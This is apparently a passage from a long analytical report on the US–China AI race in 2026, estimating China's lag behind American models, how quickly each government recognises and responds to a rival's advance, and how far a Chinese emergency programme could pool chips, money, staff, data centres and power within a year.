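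Several errors make the lag look too long. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers instead of the developer's, and a badly configured server can lower the scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse on mathematics without a particular set of instructions from its developer. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to parts of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, which may have raised American scores and made the lag look longer.

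A test that ignores price could overstate a rival's lag, depending on the task. AISI allowed every model the same amount of text per attempt, regardless of price. At list prices, a full attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. Many cheap attempts might make up for a weaker model on tasks where it is easy to check whether an attempt has worked. They would help less on a long attack in which the model stalls at the same step every time.

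The comparison with Opus 4.5 also makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because American developers sell cheap models too. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price, which scored 749 to V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it. China's best model was therefore only slightly better value than a small American model released a month earlier.

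### The range to carry forward

A reasonable working figure for China's lag at the end of 2026 is eight months, within a range of six to ten. For publicly available models, broad measurements with strict matching give similar results. CAISI found about eight months and then six, Epoch's stricter rule gives six, and Epoch's long-run average for Chinese models is seven. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an account for general readers from late 2026, gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. These measurements put the lag between public releases at six to eight months. Allowing up to two more months for models that American developers have not released extends the range to ten.

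The private tests in *How far behind are open models* support the upper half of this range. The estimates of three to four months rely on public tests or on assumptions that favour the follower, so they are too low for general ability, though they may be right for a particular skill. An estimate of when China will match a given American hacking tool should start from the four to seven months that AISI and Epoch measured for cyber tasks and add any time the American developer kept the tool private.

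The nine-month projection falls within the range but adds no evidence for it. If Chinese releases keep being delayed, as Tom's Hardware reported of Zhipu AI in November, the lag will grow towards ten months simply because time is passing. A single strong Chinese release could cut it by two or three months, so the figure needs recalculating whenever either side releases a major model.

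## How a government notices it is behind and decides to respond

A government cannot start an emergency programme until its leaders accept that they are behind. The recognition delay is the time it takes for evidence of the rival's advance to appear, for leaders to believe it, and for them to choose a response. Orders then have to reach the laboratories, and a month lost at this stage postpones the programme as much as a month lost earlier. If the programme would make the follower advance 50% faster, an eight-month delay loses it four months of progress at its original pace.

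A government can quickly find evidence that it is behind when the leading developer wants publicity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, although it gave access to only a small group of companies. Chinese commentators were also quick to believe the company. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated their reactions from the following days, found few who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims.

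The choice of a response is harder to date, because China's top leaders deliberate in private. One visible sign is a Politburo study session, where an academic usually lectures the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party on a subject that matters to the general secretary. ChinaTalk's *Xi Takes an AI Masterclass* mentions a lecturer who needed more than three months to prepare. The sessions mostly broadcast a view the general secretary already holds, so he must have recognised the problem earlier. Orders can follow much later. The Politburo studied blockchain, the technology behind digital currencies, in 2019, and in 2021 the industry ministry issued guidelines that quoted the session.

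### Beijing from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. China's government published a national AI development plan in July 2017, 16 months later. The Politburo held its first study session on AI in October 2018, 31 months after the match.

A government's first response to a rival's progress in AI can put it further behind. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies reacted before their government did. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from the German research institute MERICS, records that Baidu announced a rival chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023. The government published draft rules for such systems in April. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, recalled on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*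 that companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals.

The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025, 29 months after ChatGPT's release. ChinaTalk noticed that the two intervals were almost equal and took this as a hint of how long the Chinese system takes to process such news. But the Politburo had already called for attention to general AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT, so measuring to the 2025 session greatly overstates the delay. DeepSeek is also a likelier reason for the session's timing. The company released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Xi Jinping met its founder and other business leaders on 17 February. If officials began preparing the session in January, they would have spent about three months on it.

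### Beijing after Mythos

Mythos worried China for a more practical reason than earlier American models had, because Chinese banks, power companies and government offices use much of the same open-source software as everyone else. In comments translated by ChinaTalk, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC warned that American companies with access to Mythos could find and repair flaws in that software, while Chinese companies had to search without it. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan, an official at a Chinese state think tank, described a "startling breakthrough moment".

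Public policy hardly changed at first. The Politburo met on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement. According to Hong Kong outlet 星島頭條's *中央政治局籲深入整治「內捲式」競爭 全面實施AI+行動* (2026), it called for better AI governance and full implementation of AI Plus, the programme for using AI throughout the economy. It also listed a national computing network alongside water pipes and power grids. AI Plus and governance appeared again in the summary of the 30 July Politburo meeting in Global Times' *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026).

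The more specific measures protected technology that China already had. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. Around June the Commerce Ministry began meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China, according to Reuters' sources in The Standard's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

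By August, Chinese officials were preparing to retaliate if Washington punished China's AI companies, but planned no immediate action against American ones, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the list would include the weights of very large or top-ranked models, with exceptions for open-source technology.

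Beijing also announced plans for more computing power, but at an ordinary pace. The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* reported that the government had set aside two trillion yuan, about $295 billion, for a network of data centres over five years. That is about $59 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of the $725 billion that leading American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026, according to the paper. The comparison leaves out Chinese companies' own spending, and building is cheaper in China. In September the government published a plan to quadruple AI computing capacity by 2030, according to China Money Network's *China’s Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026). If the starting point is 2026, capacity would double every two years.

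None of this can be tied to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, and the computing plan was in the news by 8 September, too soon for officials to have drafted it in response. The October proposal came late enough to allow more time for a response, but a ministry spokesperson cited only general risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. By December the industry ministry was still promoting AI Plus and promising work on advanced chips and basic algorithms, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа.

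These measures look like normal industrial policy with a growing concern for security. There could also be a secret programme, which officials would keep out of meeting summaries and press conferences.

### Washington

China's 2017 AI plan gave the US government reason to think it was behind, and President Trump signed an executive order on American AI leadership 19 months later. AlphaGo had given no such reason, since an American company owned it. After ChatGPT's release, the government took 11 months to issue a major order, which mostly concerned safety.

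The US responded to DeepSeek's R1 faster but less steadily. Within a week, Trump called the model a wake-up call. In April 2025 his administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls, but it reversed the decision in July.

The government of the leading state, the United States, was unprepared for Mythos, a model from its own industry. In June 2026 the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners its strongest models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily switched the models off for everyone. Sheehan describes confusion from April to July about which agency was in charge. He thinks Beijing is better prepared because Chinese developers already submit test results to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before releasing a model.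 A decision in Beijing might therefore reach the laboratories sooner than one in Washington.

The clearest American call for an emergency programme came in November 2024, when the congressional commission on China proposed a Manhattan-style project. The commission wanted the project to give leading AI companies multiyear government contracts, and it asked the defence secretary to give AI the highest priority in military procurement. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered hardly any evidence that China was running such a project itself. The objection is serious because the proposal depended on the claim that the United States was racing another state to AGI.

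Congress did not set up a project to build AGI before China does. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He gave it a much narrower aim, ordering the Energy Department to combine government data and supercomputers so that AI could speed up scientific research.

| Event | Government | Early formal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
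| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Beijing | National AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months |
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | Washington | Executive order, February 2019 | 19 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Beijing | Draft rules, April 2023 | 4 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Washington | Executive order, October 2023 | 11 months |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Beijing | Politburo study session, April 2025 | 3 months |
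| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Washington | Limits on the H20 chip, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Beijing | Talks with developers, about June 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Washington | Licensing order, June 2026 | 2 months |

Both governments now respond within months, probably because they have officials who follow AI and leaders who already care about it. But these responses were all smaller decisions than an emergency programme, which would override companies' plans and other ministries' budgets. A reasonable working range is three to 12 months from the leading state's announcement until orders reach the laboratories. The lower end assumes that leaders treat a large decision almost as urgently as they treated the smaller ones, and the upper end allows for disputes over money and control. Any months in which the leading state kept its model secret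 would add to the delay. A violent shock could shorten the delay to weeks, as Hiroshima did for Stalin.

### What Beijing wants

How quickly Beijing would respond also depends on its goals. Kyle Chan and others think Chinese policy favours spreading AI through the economy over racing to AGI. According to Brookings, Chinese companies compete to make AI cheap, widely used and part of physical products such as cars and robots, and few of their leaders talk about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are exceptions.

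Official statements mostly support this reading. The slogan of the April 2025 study session includes the phrase "maintain an application-oriented approach", as translated in Sinocism's *April Politburo Study Session on AI is bad news for Nvidia*. Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is stronger evidence, because it meant giving up computing power. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China its more powerful H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that believed it was months from losing a race to AGI would probably have bought every chip it could.

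The party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) are good evidence of an urgent effort on chips, but little evidence of an effort to build AGI. Those who see a more ambitious goal cite the call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in important technologies. The technologies listed with that phrase are integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

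The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, has the stated purpose of developing AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will lead there. The institute is therefore evidence of official interest in AGI, but not of a decision to race along the American route. Chinese companies follow that route more closely. South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with the US in AI that improves itself.

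Xi seems to want AI to be widely used, while keeping the option of a concentrated effort. The Greek site enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* summarises a New York Times report that he puts practical applications ahead of AGI. In February, he told researchers and businesspeople at a technology park that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major projects.

China's current policy may be a poor guide to what Beijing would do after a shock. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals has less reason to tolerate a foreign system that can break into its power grid than a lag of several months. Chinese officials privately worried about hacking in 2026, so a threat to China's own systems is more likely to trigger an emergency programme than a fall in the model rankings.

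### Whether one programme starts another

In Gwern's scenario, an American AGI sets off a Chinese emergency programme. This is part of a wider argument that the winner of an AI race would create the competition it had hoped to avoid. Other states would hurry because they might think they will soon lose the chance to catch up. The winner gains little from its short lead unless it is willing to use it to do something drastic. Gwern asks supporters of a race to say what that drastic action would be, and suspects that governments would settle for an easier stopgap.

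Supporters reply that China is racing anyway, so by holding back the United States would only give up its lead. In September 2026, Trump said that attempts to slow AI development could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chinese companies are trying to catch up. Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) relayed a report that ByteDance was developing a rival to Mythos, and a co-founder of Z.ai promised a Chinese model of that standard before the end of 2026.

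The reply is convincing about Chinese companies, but Gwern's argument concerns the Chinese state. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much the state could add to what the companies already do. If they are advancing as fast as their chips allow, an emergency programme would add little, and an American programme would provoke little extra competition. But if the state could speed them up substantially by pooling their computing power, provoking it would be a serious mistake.

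Events after April 2026 give Gwern only partial support. Mythos alarmed Chinese officials, but the measures they are known to have taken were mostly defensive. So a demonstration of a dangerous capability doesn't necessarily lead to a visible emergency programme within a few months. But Mythos was not AGI, and it came from a company in open dispute with its own government. A declared American state project might frighten Beijing more. Both governments also moved to limit foreign access to their best models at about the same time, which suggests that restrictions can spread between rivals even when crash programmes don't.

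### Secrecy and false alarms

Beijing learned of Mythos because Anthropic chose to announce it. Had the company used the model only internally, Chinese officials would have depended on leaks and spies, and could have taken months longer to notice they were behind. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, raised the concern in a piece translated by ChinaTalk that once developers stop selling their best models, others will struggle even to find out how those models solve problems.

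China could hide a model too. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI computing power China has. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. China has concealed its early nuclear programme and whole industrial cities from foreign governments. People are harder to hide, because China has few leading AI researchers and they know one another. Outsiders know so little that when four ChinaTalk writers guessed the chance that the first Chinese model to match Mythos would stay in state hands, their answers were 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent.

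If a hidden model can't be ruled out, a government may prepare for one that doesn't exist. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, close to the measured lag. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security expert Alex Stamos called it arrogant to assume that China was not keeping better models private. His warning is reasonable, but no public test could confirm or refute it. The United States made an expensive mistake of this kind in the late 1950s, when it feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles and built up its own forces. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

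Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans raise false alarms when they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. A few well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025.

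Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, any Chinese progress can look like grounds for a crash programme. An analyst can avoid some false alarms by asking whether a report describes a goal, a resource or a working system. The plan to quadruple China's computing capacity is a goal, so it should not count towards the capacity China has now.

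### Alternatives to racing

Instead of starting an emergency programme, a state that recognises it is behind could try to slow the leader down through sabotage, such as hacking its data centres or corrupting its training runs. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would do this to any rival close to dominating them, and that the threat could discourage everyone from racing. Sabotage might cost far less than catching up. But the attacker has to know where the important work is happening, the victim can keep backup copies, and an attack on data centres could start a war. The leader might also try to stop a follower, and Gwern mentions hacking and air strikes among the possible methods.

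Negotiation is less dangerous, but the two sides want different things from it. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development worldwide and cooperation with China, but also for keeping the most advanced chips out of Chinese hands. China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt at containment. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage. After Trump and Xi met later that month, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which might reduce false alarms without limiting what either side can build.

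Besides talks, the leader could offer to share or license its technology, which Gwern lists as a way to placate a rival. Beijing might be interested, since its officials already question why Anthropic denies China access to its models for normal purposes, according to The Business Times. But a model good enough to repair software flaws can also find flaws to attack, so Washington would be giving a rival the capability it most wants to withhold.

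A follower can also wait. Its companies keep learning from published work and from the leader's products, while its government protects its own systems. Sheehan expects Beijing to take similar precautions when a Chinese company reaches the level of Mythos, giving government offices and critical infrastructure the model first so that they can repair their software before a wider release. Waiting avoids a costly race over a false alarm, but it becomes dangerous if the leader starts to use a new capability before the follower has a defence, because a programme that begins then may take too long to help.

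## What an emergency programme can speed up within a year

Within weeks of orders reaching the laboratories, a government can begin gathering the chips, money and people the country already has. Building a new data centre takes more than a year. In China, a shortage of advanced chips eventually limits nearly every measure, and making more of them takes even longer than building a data centre.

| Measure | When it starts to help | Main limit in the first year |
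|---|---|---|
| Pooling existing chips | Weeks for the first sites, months for most | Different makes, scattered sites, existing customers |
| Money | Weeks | Few advanced chips to buy |
| Staff | Weeks to months | Too little compute for extra researchers |
| New data centres | 12 to 18 months | Too few chips to fill them |
| More electricity | At once, where China has a surplus | Too few chips to use it |

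### How much compute a pool would hold

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 example, China has 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute and puts two-thirds of it into a national project. The project then has 10 per cent of the world total, ten times as much as DeepSeek has. The leading American company would have 15 to 20 per cent by 2026 or 2027, so the Chinese project would have between half and two-thirds as much.

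China's share now looks smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Two-thirds of that is just under 7 per cent of the world total. Part of the fall from 15 per cent may come from a change of method, because the earlier figure matches an Epoch AI count from May 2025 that covered only large clusters of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about an eighth, but it also counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

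The American side of the example has proved more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute, but much of it served cloud customers or ran content recommendation systems. OpenAI was on course to quadruple its compute in 2026 while the world total tripled, which would raise its share to between 13 and 20 per cent.

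| Share of world AI compute | 2025 example | With 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| China | 15% | 10% |
| Chinese national project | 10% | 7% |
| Leading US company | 15–20% | 13–20% |
| Chinese project as a share of the US company | 50–67% | 33–50% |

Counting chips gives much the same answer. Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's compute in late 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Two-thirds of that would give the Chinese project 3.1 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it quadrupled its compute, it would have nearly 7 million, and the Chinese project would have about 45 per cent as much. But China's total includes about 1 million H100-equivalents that its companies rent from foreign data centres. If the US government cut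 those off, the project would have 2.4 million, or about 35 per cent of OpenAI's total.

The tenfold gain in the original example also depends on using DeepSeek as the baseline. Alibaba and ByteDance own far more chips, so a project built around either of them would gain less from pooling.

The gain would also shrink quickly without new chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the world's stock grows at that rate, a fixed pool of chips will fall from 7 per cent of the total to under 3 per cent within a year.

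### Obstacles to pooling

When thousands of chips train one model, each does part of the work, and they repeatedly combine their results before continuing. The slowest chips hold up the rest, so mixing different makes in one training run wastes some of the faster chips' capacity. Most of China's advanced chips come from Nvidia or Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has, on paper, overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power.

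Developers have usually written their training software for Nvidia's chips and have to adapt it before it runs well on Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

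A national project could avoid part of this problem by giving each make of chip a different job. Anthropic already rents Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. The largest training run needs similar chips with fast connections, but many small experiments and copies of a finished model can run separately. Chinese policy is moving in this direction. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati describes using foreign chips for the more advanced tasks while Huawei gradually catches up.

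The chips are also spread over many sites. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) gives an official count of 52 Chinese centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A pool of 3.1 million H100-equivalents would require 38 data centres the size of Horinger.

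Training one model across several sites is hard because connections between cities are slower than connections inside a building. China has opened an experimental network linking 40 cities, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that it reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the claim needs independent testing. Even if it is correct, training a frontier model on several makes of chip across those cities would be harder.

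Pooling would also take chips from people who use them. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, according to official figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Some companies have few chips to spare. Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity after releasing Kimi K3 and stopped taking new subscribers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. A government could order such a company to hand over its chips, but the company would lose income and its customers would lose service.

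The project might be able to start with idle chips. ChinaTalk estimated demand separately and assumed that only about a fifth of China's AI chips are working at any moment. It put the amount used for training at about 128,000 H100-equivalents, a small fraction of the national total. But the author admits to a good deal of guesswork, and some of the idle chips are in transit or waiting for installation, so officials would have to find out how many they could use.

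Smuggled chips would make that harder. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The chips' owners have good reason to hide them. A government could offer an amnesty, but declaring the chips might expose the smuggling routes to American investigators.

### What China has already connected

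Beijing has started to build part of the system it would need to pool computing power. At the end of 2025 a national platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities, and officials could assign work to about 110,000 petaflops of their capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). That was about 7 per cent of the 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power China reported in total.

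China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for national scheduling of compute and possibly for very large clusters, according to The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*. One large cluster is already running. Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026) describes Sugon 8000, a system of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in Zhengzhou that is part of a national computing network and could reportedly meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for AI services. A government could hand a cluster like this to a single laboratory far more easily than it could combine dozens of company data centres.

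Beijing mostly wants to spread computing power among many users. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a decades-long plan to make computing power as easy to use as electricity. According to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, officials hope to connect the country's scattered data centres by 2028. In an emergency, Beijing could concentrate computing power instead, and the grid's scheduling system would at least show officials where some of the chips are. In the AI Futures Project's example, China starts concentrating its compute in 2026 and nearly finishes by 2027.

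Two-thirds of China's compute is an optimistic estimate of how much one project could use well within a year. If the government managed a third, the project would have just over 3 per cent of the world's compute, or between a sixth and a quarter as much as OpenAI has. That would still be a large increase for most Chinese laboratories.

### Money

The government can raise money faster than anything else on the list. Bloomberg reports that Beijing would pay for its data-centre plan mainly through central government borrowing and state investment funds, so it would not have to wait for local governments, many of which are short of cash.

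American companies still spend far more than Chinese ones. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and four Chinese companies about $102 billion, a ratio of about 7.5 to one. Adding a year's share of Beijing's $295 billion plan would lower the ratio to about 4.7 to one. Building is cheaper in China, which narrows the gap in how much land and construction the money buys, but not in how many scarce chips it buys.

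Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site cost $6.4 billion. At the same price per unit of compute, a year's share of the Chinese state plan, about $59 billion, would buy roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents, along with the buildings and equipment to run them. That would increase China's late-2026 total by about a sixth, but only if someone could supply the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

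A government could get results more quickly by paying companies to share the chips they already have. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Beijing could similarly rent chips from Alibaba or Tencent for a national project. Chinese laboratories could use the help. Epoch AI estimates that the country's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

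### Staff, secrecy and travel

A government can move engineers from companies and universities into a project within weeks, though training experienced AI researchers takes longer. The engineers it moves have to stop their existing work.

Extra researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the AI Futures Project's model, even a thousandfold increase in first-rate researchers makes progress only 25 times faster if compute stays the same. The group therefore doubts that China could make up for its shortage of chips even with two to four times as much research talent as the United States. The model concerns AI systems doing research, and nobody has tested it at that scale, but company budgets also suggest that research depends heavily on compute. OpenAI spends about six times as much on compute as on labour, according to the group.

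Drafted engineers would probably be most useful for adapting software to Huawei's chips. This work doesn't require an AI breakthrough, and it would make more of the pooled compute usable.

Strict secrecy would make good researchers harder to recruit and keep. The AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and banned their phones. China could forbid them to leave, but that would not make them work well, and talented people outside the project would try to avoid joining it.

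Travel limits would keep researchers from emigrating or taking secrets abroad. They would also cut the project off from conferences and informal conversations, where researchers learn unpublished methods. Isolation would probably hurt China more than the United States, because a follower has more to learn from the leader than the reverse. A less damaging approach would protect the project's model weights and most important results while letting most staff travel and publish.

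### Data centres and power

China usually builds a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, developers have built or planned 89 data centres and committed to about 15 gigawatts of capacity. Most of one large data-centre park there was built in two years, without public opposition, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which relays CNN's reporting.

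A data centre begun on the first day of an emergency would probably not open within the year. An emergency programme could finish projects already under construction sooner by sending them more workers and equipment. Announced projects are a poor guide to what the programme could finish, because the roughly 50 gigawatts that China has in preparation include sites where construction has not started.

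Electricity is even less of a problem. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. China's computing centres used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours that year, only 1.6 per cent of the country's electricity, according to Global Times. American data centres used about 192 billion in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the national total. Electricity in Ulanqab costs about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing.

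China appears to be much shorter of AI chips than of buildings and power. By late 2026 it had about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the United States had 56, so China had more than two-fifths as much capacity but only about a seventh as much AI compute. The comparison is inexact because some data centres do other kinds of work. The essay series Situational Awareness argued in 2024 that power would limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and that China could build faster than the United States. China's power surplus would be a decisive advantage in an emergency if that were true, but a shortage of chips would make it less useful.

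Cheap electricity can make up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese ones with the same power, so a Chinese data centre would have only 40 per cent of the compute of an American one using the same electricity. China could match the American site by building one with 2.5 times as much power, but it would also need many more of its own chips, and it doesn't have enough.

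Cheaper power would also save a project little money. Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts. At Ulanqab's price, powering them for a year would cost about $80 million, excluding cooling. That is just over 1 per cent of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building and equipping the site. Paying Beijing's price would add only about $100 million a year.

Within a year, chips are more likely than energy to decide the contest. By Heffernan's own estimate, all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. He still expects energy to be decisive, which could happen over a longer period if China learns to make far more chips and American companies can't get enough power.

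### One national project or many laboratories

Central direction would end much duplicated work. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all train their own general models, and each has to learn things the others already know. In a single project, teams could tell one another which experiments had failed. The project could also attempt a training run that needs half the available chips, which no company could do if ten companies each had a tenth.

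But the rivalry has also produced much of China's progress, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi models and Z.ai's GLM models. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that having dozens of capable developers protects China if one or two of them make bad choices. It is also hard to predict which developers will succeed. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan is best known for delivering food. According to Gul, Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a strong model trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026. A government choosing a national champion in 2022 would probably have overlooked both companies.

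The duplication is also less wasteful than it looks, because Chinese developers publish a lot of their work. Z.ai can study a DeepSeek model without repeating all the work that went into it. A secret national project would lose some of this exchange when it needed faster progress.

Centralisation makes most sense when the follower knows what it wants to build. Beria's organisation was well suited to copying the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet government kept its order for a larger version of its first hydrogen bomb in force for more than a year after theorists had found a better design. A single Chinese project might likewise do well at matching a particular American model, because it could test the model's abilities and would partly know the general methods behind it. A single project would be riskier for keeping up with a leader that was still discovering new methods, because officials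 could commit most of the country's chips to the wrong one.

As a compromise, Beijing could pool the chips but let three or four laboratories compete for them, giving a larger share to those with the best results. This would avoid the delay of merging companies whose staff use different software and have spent years as rivals. But officials would have to judge the results quickly and fairly, and a laboratory with good political connections might keep its chips after falling behind. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* predicts that the companies' rivalry will make it difficult to concentrate compute at all. In an emergency Beijing could overrule the companies, but it would still need their engineers to cooperate.

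### If the United States were behind

An American programme would have far more chips to pool. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the government gathered two-thirds of that, the programme would have three to five times as much compute as OpenAI used. The obstacles would be similar to China's, since the companies use several makes of chip and have promised much of their capacity to customers. The companies could also challenge a government order in court.

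Power and construction would be harder for the United States than for China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* identifies energy as the main constraint on new AI data centres outside China. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Local opposition is also growing. These problems would matter less in the first year, because most of the chips in an American pool would already have buildings and electricity.

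## Chips and chipmaking tools, which take years

Once an emergency programme has pooled a country's existing chips, it needs new ones to keep growing. The AI chips China makes have, in total, a few per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia sells, and China has only a prototype of the machine it would need to close the gap. A Chinese programme could also import chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad, but all three became harder in 2026.

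### From lithography machine to cluster

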